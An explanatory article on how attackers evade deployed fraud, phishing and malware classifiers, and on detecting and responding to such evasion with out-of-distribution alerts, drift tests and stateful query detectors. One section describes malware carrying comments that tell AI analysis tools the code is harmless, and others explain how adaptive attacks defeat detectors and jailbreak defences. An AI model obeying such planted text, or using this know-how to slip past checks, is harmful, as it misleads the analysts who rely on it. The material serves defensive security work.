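# Responding to adversarial evasion of deployed classifiers: alerts, fallback routing and retraining

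## What an evasion incident is and what real ones look like

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Banks use classifiers to detect fraudulent payments, email providers to catch spam, security companies to recognise malware, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. In each case, some people profit when the classifier errs. Evasion means altering an input so that a deployed classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, without changing the model. For example, a phisher may blur the logo on a fake login page or put invisible characters inside the words of an email. An input altered on purpose to make a model misclassify it is called an adversarial example.

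Responding to evasion involves both security work and maintaining a statistical model. Someone has to notice, through an alert or the resulting losses, that bad inputs are getting through, and then establish that a person is behind it. The company can clean or restrict its inputs, send some traffic to other models or human reviewers, and train and release a new version of the classifier. How much each step can help depends on where the classifier sits in the larger system.

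### From input to action

A model rarely works on a raw payment or file. BlackBerry (2019), whose Cylance product scans files for malware, explains that a parser usually first extracts features from a file, meaning any aspect of it that software can measure or interpret, and a mathematical algorithm then works on those features. For a payment, the features might include the amount, the merchant and the age of the account. The algorithm returns a score, and the system blocks or allows the input depending on which side of a threshold the score falls.

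The company learns whether a payment was fraudulent later, if at all. A cardholder notices a strange charge and disputes it, the bank reverses the payment, and the company receives a chargeback, often weeks after it approved the purchase. Label delay is the time between deciding on a payment and learning whether it was fraudulent. A blocked payment produces no chargeback, so the company must find out in some other way whether that customer was honest.

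Recall is the share of bad inputs that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold raises both. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) reports that operators tune phishing detectors to keep false alarms rare, and that a significant number of phishing sites get past them as a result.

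Many systems have more than one cut-off. Draganovic and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector, at a company they call Sigma, that compares each web page with the genuine sites of well-known brands. A page that closely resembles a brand's site but isn't genuine gets a high confidence score, and the system treats it as phishing. A page that resembles none of the sites gets a low score, and the system lets it pass. Pages with scores in between go into a queue for security analysts, and Sigma uses these hard cases to build better detectors.

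Other systems stack several checks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The top layers are meant to stop high-volume attacks, such as sending many variants to see which ones pass. Deep learning is most useful at the bottom layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so spammers get little feedback. An input that fools one model may therefore still be stopped by another layer. However good the model is, a weakness in the parser can also let an attacker through.

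### Evasion, poisoning and drift

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants malicious examples in the training data, so the trained model is faulty from the start. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, cite a real case in which attackers poisoned malware detection at VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it labelled harmless files as malware.

Evasion and poisoning call for different remedies. A company can often repair a poisoned model by going back to a version trained before the bad data arrived. In an evasion incident, the model hasn't changed, and an older version will probably have the same gap. Evasion can also lead to accidental poisoning. If the company retrains while its records still label the fraudulent payments that got through as legitimate, the new model learns to approve more of them.

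Drift is any change over time in the inputs or in what they mean. For example, shoppers behave differently in December, or a bank redesigns its login page. Innocent changes like these can raise the error rate as much as an attack does. Attacks also cause drift, so a shift in the statistics is rarely enough to tell whether an attack is happening.

Evasion becomes an incident when someone bypasses the classifier deliberately and repeatedly, and the bypass causes harm or would cause it if nobody stepped in. A filter with 80% recall misses one fraud in five even when nobody is studying it, but those misses call for routine maintenance rather than incident response. The definition includes a working bypass that a researcher demonstrates before any criminal has used it, because harm would follow if the company ignored it. The company has to respond even though it has lost nothing yet.

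### A payments company, invented for illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that a payments company scores 10 million payments a day, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. Its classifier blocks 8,000 of the fraudulent payments, a recall of 80%, and also blocks 20,000 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of about 0.2%. At $100 each, the 2,000 frauds it misses cost $200,000 a day.

A group of fraudsters then works out how to make its purchases look ordinary in one merchant category. The category is a slice, a part of the traffic that the company can monitor separately, and it normally has 50,000 payments a day. The group adds 3,000 fraudulent payments a day, and 2,700 of them get through.

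| Illustrative daily figures | Before | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Payments scored | 10,000,000 | 10,003,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 10,000 | 13,000 |
| Frauds blocked | 8,000 | 8,300 |
| Frauds let through | 2,000 | 4,700 |
| Recall | 80% | 64% |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total blocks | 28,000 | 28,300 |
| Loss at $100 per fraud | $200,000 | $470,000 |

Losses more than double, but the numbers the company can see on the same day barely move. Total blocks rise by about 1% and total traffic by 0.03%, both small enough to be ordinary variation. Recall falls sharply, but nobody can calculate it until the chargebacks come in, and each day of waiting costs another $270,000. The change is easier to see in the slice, where traffic rises by 6%. If fraud had been spread evenly before the campaign, the category would have gone from about 50 fraudulent payments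 a day to about 3,050.

### The Cylance bypass of 2019

On 18 July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight announced a way to get known malware past CylancePROTECT, BlackBerry's antivirus product, which relies heavily on machine learning. The product appeared to give special treatment to files associated with a video game, so the researchers appended text strings from that game to malicious files. SecurityWeek reported that they claimed a success rate of over 83% on 384 files, including well-known malware such as Emotet and Dridex.

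Skylight had given the vendor no chance to prepare a patch. By 21 July BlackBerry had confirmed the flaw but disputed its size, writing that the technique got around one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances and was not a universal bypass. To fix the flaw, engineers added controls to the parser to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. They also strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features most open to tampering. BlackBerry had already applied the fix to files scored in its cloud and planned to update the software on customers' machines within days.

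Skylight thought a real fix would take longer. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight's Adi Ashkenazy said that to remove the underlying bias, the vendor would probably have to change how it selected features, depend far less on strings, retrain the model and validate it rigorously. Ashkenazy called this doable but "not comparable to sending out a new virus signature". Both sides may well have been right, because a vendor can block a known bypass in days and still have a model that relies too heavily on features an attacker can easily add.

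BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to check the repaired product, and reported the result that September in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). The outside check is worth copying, even though the vendor commissioned it. CERT/CC (2019), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that machine learning "will remain vulnerable to attacker manipulation" and told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside it.

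### What phishers did to a commercial detector

Skylight's bypass of Cylance was a demonstration by researchers. To learn what criminals do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database (2019), a public catalogue of AI failures. The database lists the Cylance bypass, but they found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a well-known security company for data from a deep-learning phishing-page detector that it was running on live traffic.

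In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples. Their scores lay close to the decision boundary, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were out of distribution, meaning they resembled nothing in the training set. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. The 9,000 is therefore a count of hard cases and a poor measure of attacks. Later papers describe the samples less precisely. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, call them false negatives, and Draganovic and colleagues write of "evasions".

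Apruzzese and colleagues also selected 100 evasive pages and worked out by eye what each phisher had done. The case has an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, lists how many pages used each trick. The most common trick was changing the style of the company's name, on 25 pages. Phishers blurred the logo on 23 pages and cropped it on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 and the logo on 13, and used a different logo on 12. Stretched logos, patterned backgrounds and disguised login forms made up most of the rest. The counts add up to 147, which means many of the pages must have combined two or more tricks. Anyone with an image editor could do most of this, and the researchers note that such tactics have been known for decades.

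The paper's title refers to the method that academics usually study. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would move the model's score, and an attacker who has it can compute a tiny alteration that flips the answer. The paper reports no sign of this in the phishing pages. It is hard to prove from a finished page how it was made, so the paper allows that some attackers may compute gradients without leaving proof. As late as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. Whether attackers use them may matter less than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of Gmail's file router, assumes that an attacker could run much the same search with random guesses.

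Attackers probably prefer simple tricks because they take less work. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Researchers tend to measure an attacker's effort in queries, but people who run fraud as a business also count working hours.

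Whether the 100 pages did any harm is less clear. According to the ATLAS entry, they evaded the visual-similarity model, but other components of the detection system caught them. A phishing page must also fool a person. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 people after telling them the study was about phishing. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw pages that had evaded a detector, including some from the set of 100. People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing, so the tricks that got past the model made the pages less convincing to people. Pages that the researchers had altered themselves mostly fooled people as well as unaltered ones did, except when the alterations were typos.

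Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing, which is closer to real life. Some of the evasive pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people recognised other pages as phishing at once. The number of pages that get past a classifier is therefore a weak guide to harm, and an analyst with a full queue does better to start with the pages that would fool a customer.

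### Malware that addresses the analyst's AI

Since 2025, malware authors have been targeting a newer kind of classifier, the language model. Security teams now extract the text from a suspicious file and give it to a model, which returns a verdict or explains to an analyst what the code does. In October 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) surveyed malware that carries plain-language instructions meant to mislead such a model. The survey, from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

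The earliest of the four, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its author put a two-line comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, claiming that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. The script contains no code for prime numbers, and the comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine was a variant of FRUITSHELL; people had just copied the comment.

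This fits the definition of evasion, since the attacker changes the file and leaves the model alone. It can work because the model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, and may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in only about 35% of test runs, and how often they have changed a real verdict is unknown. But adding the comment takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying even at poor odds. The text has to be readable for the model to process it, so defenders can scan for it. Fetterman advises companies to keep their AI tools and build them to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction.

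Attackers have also begun to use AI agents to build malware and test it against endpoint security products, which watch individual computers for signs of an intrusion. The security company Sophos found one such operation, as Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reported in June. Its central tool produced custom Windows programs and had nearly 80 modules for testing ways around the defences. Some years earlier, Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos's AI group, said in a tweet reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues that the expensive part of cybercrime was engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not computing an adversarial example. An AI agent that writes and tests code makes that engineering cheaper. Endpoint products also use rules and behavioural checks, so the Sophos finding does not show how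 much of the effort went into beating machine-learning models.

### A thin public record

MITRE ATLAS, the main catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is small. A 2025 release contained 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The same release graded the evidence behind each technique: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a test in which a friendly team plays the attacker) or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. By May 2026 the project had added more than 20 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, highlight its wider coverage of AI agents and language models, so less of the new material is relevant to someone who runs a fraud filter.

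The catalogue also contains fewer real attacks than entries, because some entries describe red-team exercises. PromptRiskDB's copy marks the phishing case as an incident, but it marks *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* as an exercise because MITRE's red team carried it out. Despite its name, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* also describes a red team's work.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, went through four ATLAS cases and found criminals in only one:

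- At Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, researchers found source code and credentials on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to prepare an evasion, but the case describes none.
- Proofpoint, an email security company, was attaching its model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers at another firm, Silent Break Security, used them to train a copy of the model and then designed emails against the copy that also evaded the original. They relied on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another.
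- Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software, tested its own malware detector and got altered files past it.
- In China in 2018, two fraudsters made lifelike images from high-definition photographs and fed them to a facial-recognition system through a phone that bypassed its own camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

The fraudsters succeeded by brute force, since the app appears to have let them try as often as they liked without penalty. Eykholt and colleagues point out that such unrestricted probing also helped the researchers in the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases, and that ordinary monitoring might have caught it before any evasion succeeded. In their small experiment with an image classifier, an attacker who could see only the model's outputs needed about 63 queries on average to fool it, and successive queries were very similar.

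Some companies may not report attacks because they don't notice them. None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed reported monitoring their models for adversarial threats, and almost none had tested a model against such threats before release. Most worked on applications such as sales forecasting and transcription, and none named a fraud, spam or malware filter as their main application, so the interviews are weak evidence about teams that expect attacks. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), many security teams lack the skills to detect attacks, and organisations may lack the incentive to identify and disclose them. Companies that do detect an attack rarely tell their peers, customers or the government. Vendors also have a commercial reason to stay silent, because describing a bypass in detail reveals the weakness to customers and future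 attackers.

Organisations that do want to report incidents have had no agreed format. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that they had no guidance on how to describe an AI security incident and proposed a taxonomy, which ETSI, a European standards body, adopted as the basis for a reporting standard. The broader incident databases are far larger than ATLAS but often don't name the company involved. In November 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) counted 9,001 AI incidents of every kind across three databases. Malicious use, a category much wider than evasion, accounted for 3,828 of them, and 1,706 of those records named no company that had built or run the AI.

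## Reading out-of-distribution alerts

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector raises an alert when an input looks unlike the model's training data. It is attractive in an evasion incident because it scores each payment when the classifier does, without waiting for chargebacks. An OOD check would probably have flagged many of the unfamiliar pages that the commercial phishing detector misclassified.

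All of these detectors reduce an input to one number and compare it with a cut-off. Engineers usually set the cut-off using ordinary traffic, for example so that 99% of ordinary payments pass. This requires no examples of attacks, which helps because nobody knows what the next attack will look like. But a cut-off set this way fixes only the rate of false alarms, not the share of attacks that the detector catches.

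### Scores from the classifier's own output

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes first computes one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If f_i is the logit for class i, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The simplest OOD detector takes the largest of these probabilities and raises an alert when it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this number can be misleading but is still useful. A network trained to read handwritten digits assigned random noise to some digit with 91% probability on average. But familiar inputs tended to score higher still. With a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, a familiar photograph scored higher than an unrelated scene in 95% of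 random pairs.

The result was much worse for a network trained on grammar from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs. It gave the newspaper text the higher probability only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is probably the better guide to an evasion campaign, because weblogs read a lot like newspapers and a fraudster's payments are meant to look like ordinary ones.

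The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the same logits differently. In its simplest form it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i}$$

and a high energy triggers the alert. Suppose, for illustration, that one payment has logits of 8 for "legitimate" and 2 for "fraud", and another has 3 and −3. The gap is 6 in both cases, so both payments get a top probability of 0.998. Their energies are −8.0 and −3.0. If 99% of ordinary payments have an energy below −4, only the second payment raises an alert. Softmax cancels out anything that raises or lowers all the logits together, and the energy score keeps it.

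Liu and colleagues compare two real images, one familiar to the classifier and one not. Their top softmax probabilities are nearly the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, with cut-offs that passed 95% of the familiar ones, the softmax detector missed 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy detector missed 33%. Switching to energy doesn't help a fraud model with a single logit, because its energy depends only on that logit and so carries the same information as the fraud score.

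### Distance from the training data

Just before it computes the logits, a network holds a list of numbers that summarises the input, called a feature vector. Other detectors measure how far this vector lies from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in a direction where the data seldom vary. Write z for the input's feature vector, μ_c for the average vector of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

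$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a class is centred on (0, 0) and has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A payment at (4, 0) is two standard deviations out on the first feature, so its score is −4. A payment at (2, 2) is one standard deviation out on the first feature and four on the second, so its score is −(1 + 16) = −17. The second payment is closer to the centre in straight-line distance but far more unusual for the class, and a cut-off of −10 would flag only the second.

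This method assumes that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the assumption on their own network's features, and it failed. Their detector does without it. It scales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data:

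$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

A payment with features (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) after scaling. If the training data held just three vectors, (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the distances to them would be 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89. With k = 2, the score is the second-smallest distance, 0.63, and a cut-off of 0.5 would produce an alert. In practice k is larger. Sun and colleagues used 50 for the comparison below, in which all four detectors worked on the same kind of image classifier and every cut-off passed 95% of familiar images.

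| Detector | Unfamiliar images missed, average | Lowest and highest of five image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58% | 45% to 66% |
| Energy | 38% | 10% to 55% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 6% to 84% |
| Nearest neighbour | 29% | 19% to 48% |

The spread in the last column matters more to a company than the average. The Mahalanobis detector missed almost none of one set and most of another, so a company can only choose sensibly by testing the candidates on its own past incidents. The test images were also harmless, and nobody had designed them to evade detection. A detector that passes 95% of ordinary inputs flags the other 5%, which would mean 500,000 alerts a day for the hypothetical payments company.

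### How many alerts are attacks

Suppose the company chooses a stricter cut-off, with a false alarm rate of 1%. On 10 million payments that still makes 100,000 alerts a day before any campaign begins. The fraudsters then send their 3,000 payments, and suppose the detector flags half of them. The share of alerts that come from the campaign is

$$\frac{A\,d}{A\,d + N f} = \frac{3{,}000 \times 0.5}{3{,}000 \times 0.5 + 10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01} \approx 1.5\%$$

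where A is the number of attack payments, d the share of them that the detector flags, N the number of other payments and f the false alarm rate. An analyst who opened 100 alerts at random would expect to find one or two from the campaign. A better detector would hardly help. If it flagged all 3,000, the share would still be under 3%, because N is so large.

Looking only at the affected merchant category shrinks N from 10 million to 50,000 and leaves the campaign whole.

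| Illustrative daily figures | All payments | Affected category |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without the campaign | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| False alarms at 1% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Campaign payments flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Total alerts | 101,500 | 2,000 |
| Share of alerts from the campaign | 1.5% | 75% |

With the same detector and cut-off, alerts rise by 1.5% across the company, which a busy Monday could explain. In the category under attack, they quadruple, and three in four of those alerts are attacks.

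Most of the other alerts come from people doing something new. A customer buys a tent abroad, or a merchant starts selling gift cards, and an honest payment looks unusual. A single alert is therefore weak evidence of evasion. The assumption that the detector flags half the campaign is optimistic, because the group has learned how to make its payments look ordinary. If they triggered alerts at the same 1% rate as everyone else's, the campaign would add 30 alerts a day. The category would go from 500 to 530, an increase too small to notice, so a normal alert count is only weak evidence that there is no evasion.

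### Comparing a batch with a reference period

A campaign may shift the overall pattern of traffic even when no single payment looks odd. Batch tests compare a day or an hour of traffic with an earlier period. Credit scorers have long used the population stability index (PSI), which sorts both batches into the same bins and adds up the differences:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

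p_i and q_i are the shares of the reference batch and the new batch that fall in bin i. A common rule of thumb is that a value of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that this rule has been criticized because the value that chance alone can produce falls as the samples grow and rises with the number of bins.

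Suppose the category's payments normally fall evenly into ten bins by fraud score, and all 3,000 campaign payments land in one of them. That bin's share rises from 10% to 15.1%, and each of the others falls to 9.4%. The PSI is only 0.024, a tenth of the rule-of-thumb value, so the rule would miss the campaign. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a better threshold, which is a standard chi-square value multiplied by the sum of one over each sample size. For batches of 50,000 and 53,000 payments, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.001 only once in a thousand comparisons, and the campaign's PSI is more than twenty times that.

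The same test detects no change when run on all 10 million payments, because the PSI is less than a millionth, well within chance. Batch tests therefore need slices as much as single-input alerts do. With 50,000 payments a day, they will also detect changes too small to matter, such as a price rise at one large shop. It therefore makes sense to compare today's PSI with its usual day-to-day values in the same slice, as well as with the theoretical limit.

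Engineers can test for a shift without choosing bins by hand. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting a shift in image data. They got the best results by running the old and new batches through an already trained classifier and testing whether its outputs differed. They also found it helpful to train a second model to tell new inputs from old ones. An analyst can start by reading the inputs that such a model rates most likely to be new.

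These tests measure how much the traffic has changed but don't identify the cause. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) criticizes existing drift detectors for comparing two distributions without analysing the content of the new inputs. An attacker can also change the traffic in ways a given test misses. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, constructed data streams with real drift that commonly used methods failed to detect. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), hostile drift differs from ordinary drift in that an attacker studies the detection system and tries to leave no trail.

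### Slices, cut-offs and waiting times

A slice helps reveal an attack only if the attack is concentrated in it. If the group spread its 3,000 payments over 200 categories of the same size, each would get 15 more payments a day and seven or eight more alerts, on top of 500. The best slices are defined by something the attacker can't easily vary, such as the merchant category where the trick works, the country where the money comes out or, for a malware scanner, the file type. Very thin slices are noisy. A slice with 500 payments a day averages five alerts, but by chance alone it would reach ten about one day in thirty.

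Tightening the detector's cut-off produces fewer alerts, but a larger share of them are real attacks. Suppose that lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% also reduces the share of the campaign caught from half to a tenth. The category would then have 50 false alarms and 300 real ones, so 86% of its alerts would be attacks. That saves analysts a lot of work here, but a campaign a tenth the size would add only 30 alerts.

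The slice also needs a rule for how many alerts, over what period, should trigger an alarm. The category normally has about 21 alerts an hour, and the campaign raises that to about 83. If the threshold were 40 an hour and payments arrived steadily, chance would set off the alarm about once in 8,000 hours. But watching 200 categories around the clock means 4,800 checks a day, and so a false alarm roughly every other day. Adding countries, devices, card types and account ages, with 200 slices each, would raise that to about three false alarms a day.

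Raising the limit from 40 to 45 alerts an hour cuts the false alarms to about one every two weeks, and the campaign still easily exceeds it. However, the company will miss smaller campaigns that reach 40 alerts an hour but not 45. Real traffic comes in bursts, so these figures are a best case, and each slice's limit should be based on its own history at that hour of the week.

Many teams would add a persistence rule, under which an alarm counts only if the level stays high for, for example, three hours in a row. At $270,000 a day, the two extra hours cost $22,500 in this example. The rule removes most false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a flash sale, which also lasts several hours. It also gives attackers a reason to work in short bursts, so a limit on the daily total is worth keeping too.

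### Catching someone who probes the model

Before starting a campaign, attackers may need to find inputs that evade the classifier. Automated attacks often do this by sending the model long runs of nearly identical inputs and keeping each change that helps. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for this search. It stores compressed versions of each account's recent images and measures the average distance between a new image and its nearest stored neighbours. If that distance is too small, the company closes the account. The researchers set the cut-off so that 0.1% of the training images would have triggered it. The detector can't catch an attacker who perfects an input on a copy of the model and relies on it fooling the deployed model too.

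Attackers can also open more accounts, so Blacklight (Li, Shan et al., 2020) pools the queries of all accounts. It computes short codes from pieces of each image and looks for earlier images that share many of them. It detected most of the tested attacks within two to six queries, although those attacks normally needed thousands. When it rejected every query it detected, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%.

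That result held for about three years. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out that every rejection reveals something about the detector's similarity threshold. Attacks adapted to use this information went from almost no success to almost 100% against four such detectors, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues. A defender can flag looser matches, but this also flags more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses this trade-off. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues for judging queries in groups, because comparing them in pairs produces false positives and is easier to evade.

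Attacks and defences both advanced again in 2026. In January, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presented an attack with a randomised variant that evades Blacklight, although Blacklight still caught between 95% and 100% of the runs of the older attacks in the comparison. In June, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) presented a detector that also tracks how scores change over time. Frames from a security camera are as alike as an attacker's queries, but an attacker chooses each query in response to the last score, so the scores follow a pattern. The detector found all the attack sequences, with a false positive rate of at most 0.06, against 0.42 for an earlier method, and it withstood the 2023 attack. For language-model safeguards, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't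 Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that grouping similar queries cut the success rates of two attacks from 77% and 80% to 0% and 9%, but that adapted attacks reached up to 100%.

Most of this work concerns images, where honest users rarely send the same picture with tiny changes. But people often repeat the same payment, such as for a coffee every morning, so a payments company would do better to look for a run of attempts in which one detail changes after each decline. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries after detection before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query was detected.

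### Attackers who know about the detector

The same thing happened earlier to detectors that examine one input at a time. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did significantly worse than claimed even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

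On handwritten digits, two of the ten detectors, both trained on adversarial examples, caught at least 98% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade them. On small colour photographs, they caught 70% of such attacks, with a false positive rate of 40%. Carlini and Wagner then searched for digit images that would fool both the classifier and the detector. They succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

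The 2018 Mahalanobis paper reported a detector that caught 95.8% of the inputs from one strong attack at a 5% false alarm rate, but it used existing attacks on the classifier, which is an easier test than an attack tailored to the detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to distrust such numbers. Tramèr's detector is a classifier that may decline to answer. Suppose it is reliable up to a distance ε, meaning that it labels the original input correctly and, for any altered version within ε, either gives the right label or declines. Tramèr proved that one could turn it into an ordinary classifier that always answers and is reliable up to ε/2.

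The proof starts with an input that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector labels this input, the label is correct. If the detector rejects it, we search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector labels. The search must succeed because the original input lies within that range. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it is also correct.

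The search would take far too long to run, so the method is useful for checking claims about detectors, not for building classifiers. At the time, the best classifiers for a standard set of small photographs withstood about 79% of attacks at a certain distance. A claim that a detector withstands 90% at twice that distance implies that a classifier could withstand 90% at the original distance, which would have been a breakthrough. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Other researchers had broken many of those 12 after they were published.

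The theorem covers every alteration within a fixed distance. A phisher who swaps a logo or writes a new page isn't bound by that distance, and most real attackers don't search for the worst case. OOD detectors can still be useful against them, because an attacker who doesn't know about the detector may well trigger it. But a company can't assume that a detector that worked last month will still work once attackers have noticed their losses.

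### Malware drift detectors under attack

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tests a set-up close to what a security company might run. A classifier labels each new file as malware or harmless. A separate drift detector ranks the month's files by how much they differ from the training data, and analysts inspect the top 500. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the detector ranks it outside the top 500.

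The study used two collections of real software. The Windows set had about 22,000 training files and 6,212 new files, and the Android set had about 45,000 training files and 4,103 new files. Analysts inspected between 8% and 12% of the new files, a larger share than most payments companies could inspect.

The study covers two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE trains a network to compress each file into a short vector, so that files of the same class end up close together. It treats a file as drifting if its distance from the centre of each class is unusually large for that class. Transcendent uses a file's distance from the boundary between the classes to measure how typical it is of each. It multiplies how typical the file is of its predicted class by how untypical it is of the other, and a low score means drift. For example, a file predicted to be harmless that is more typical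 than 60% of harmless training files but only 10% of malware would score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

The attackers in the experiment knew 10% of the training data. They trained their own models on it, found one alteration to apply to all malware, and relied on it to work against the target classifier too. They could only add to a file, since removing content might break it, and on Windows they could change only 17 of 2,381 features. Against the classifier alone, their success rate on Windows files rose from about 78% with the smallest alterations to between 96% and 100% with the largest, and on Android from about 72% to between 95% and 99%.

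With CADE in place, a bigger alteration could make the attack less successful. The classifier labeled the altered files harmless, but they no longer resembled any real harmless program, so CADE ranked them as drifting and they went to an analyst. Transcendent was less likely to flag large alterations. They moved files far onto the harmless side of the classifier's boundary, and Transcendent treats distance from the boundary as a sign that a file is normal. The attacks were most successful when Transcendent used the malware classifier's own features instead of those of a separately trained network. This gives a company good reason to choose a detector that doesn't share features with its classifier.

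Yang and colleagues also tried poisoning, in which the attacker adds a hidden marker to harmless programs and uploads them to a file-sharing service where the company gets training data. The programs are correctly labeled as harmless, but after retraining, the classifier tends to treat anything with the marker as harmless, including malware. On Windows files, an attack with 100 poisoned programs succeeded 87% to 100% of the time against the classifier alone.

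Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the marked malware easier for a drift detector to catch. A compressing network has to keep its training files distinguishable, and room near the centre of the harmless class is limited. In one small network, increasing the number of poisoned Windows files from 100 to 1,000 raised the marked malware's average distance from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33, where a detector was more likely to flag it. In a larger network, which had enough room, the distance hardly changed.

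Relying on these setbacks for the attacker would be risky. Each alteration in the study targeted a copy of either the classifier or the compressing network, never both together. Carlini and Wagner defeated the detectors of 2017 by attacking both together.

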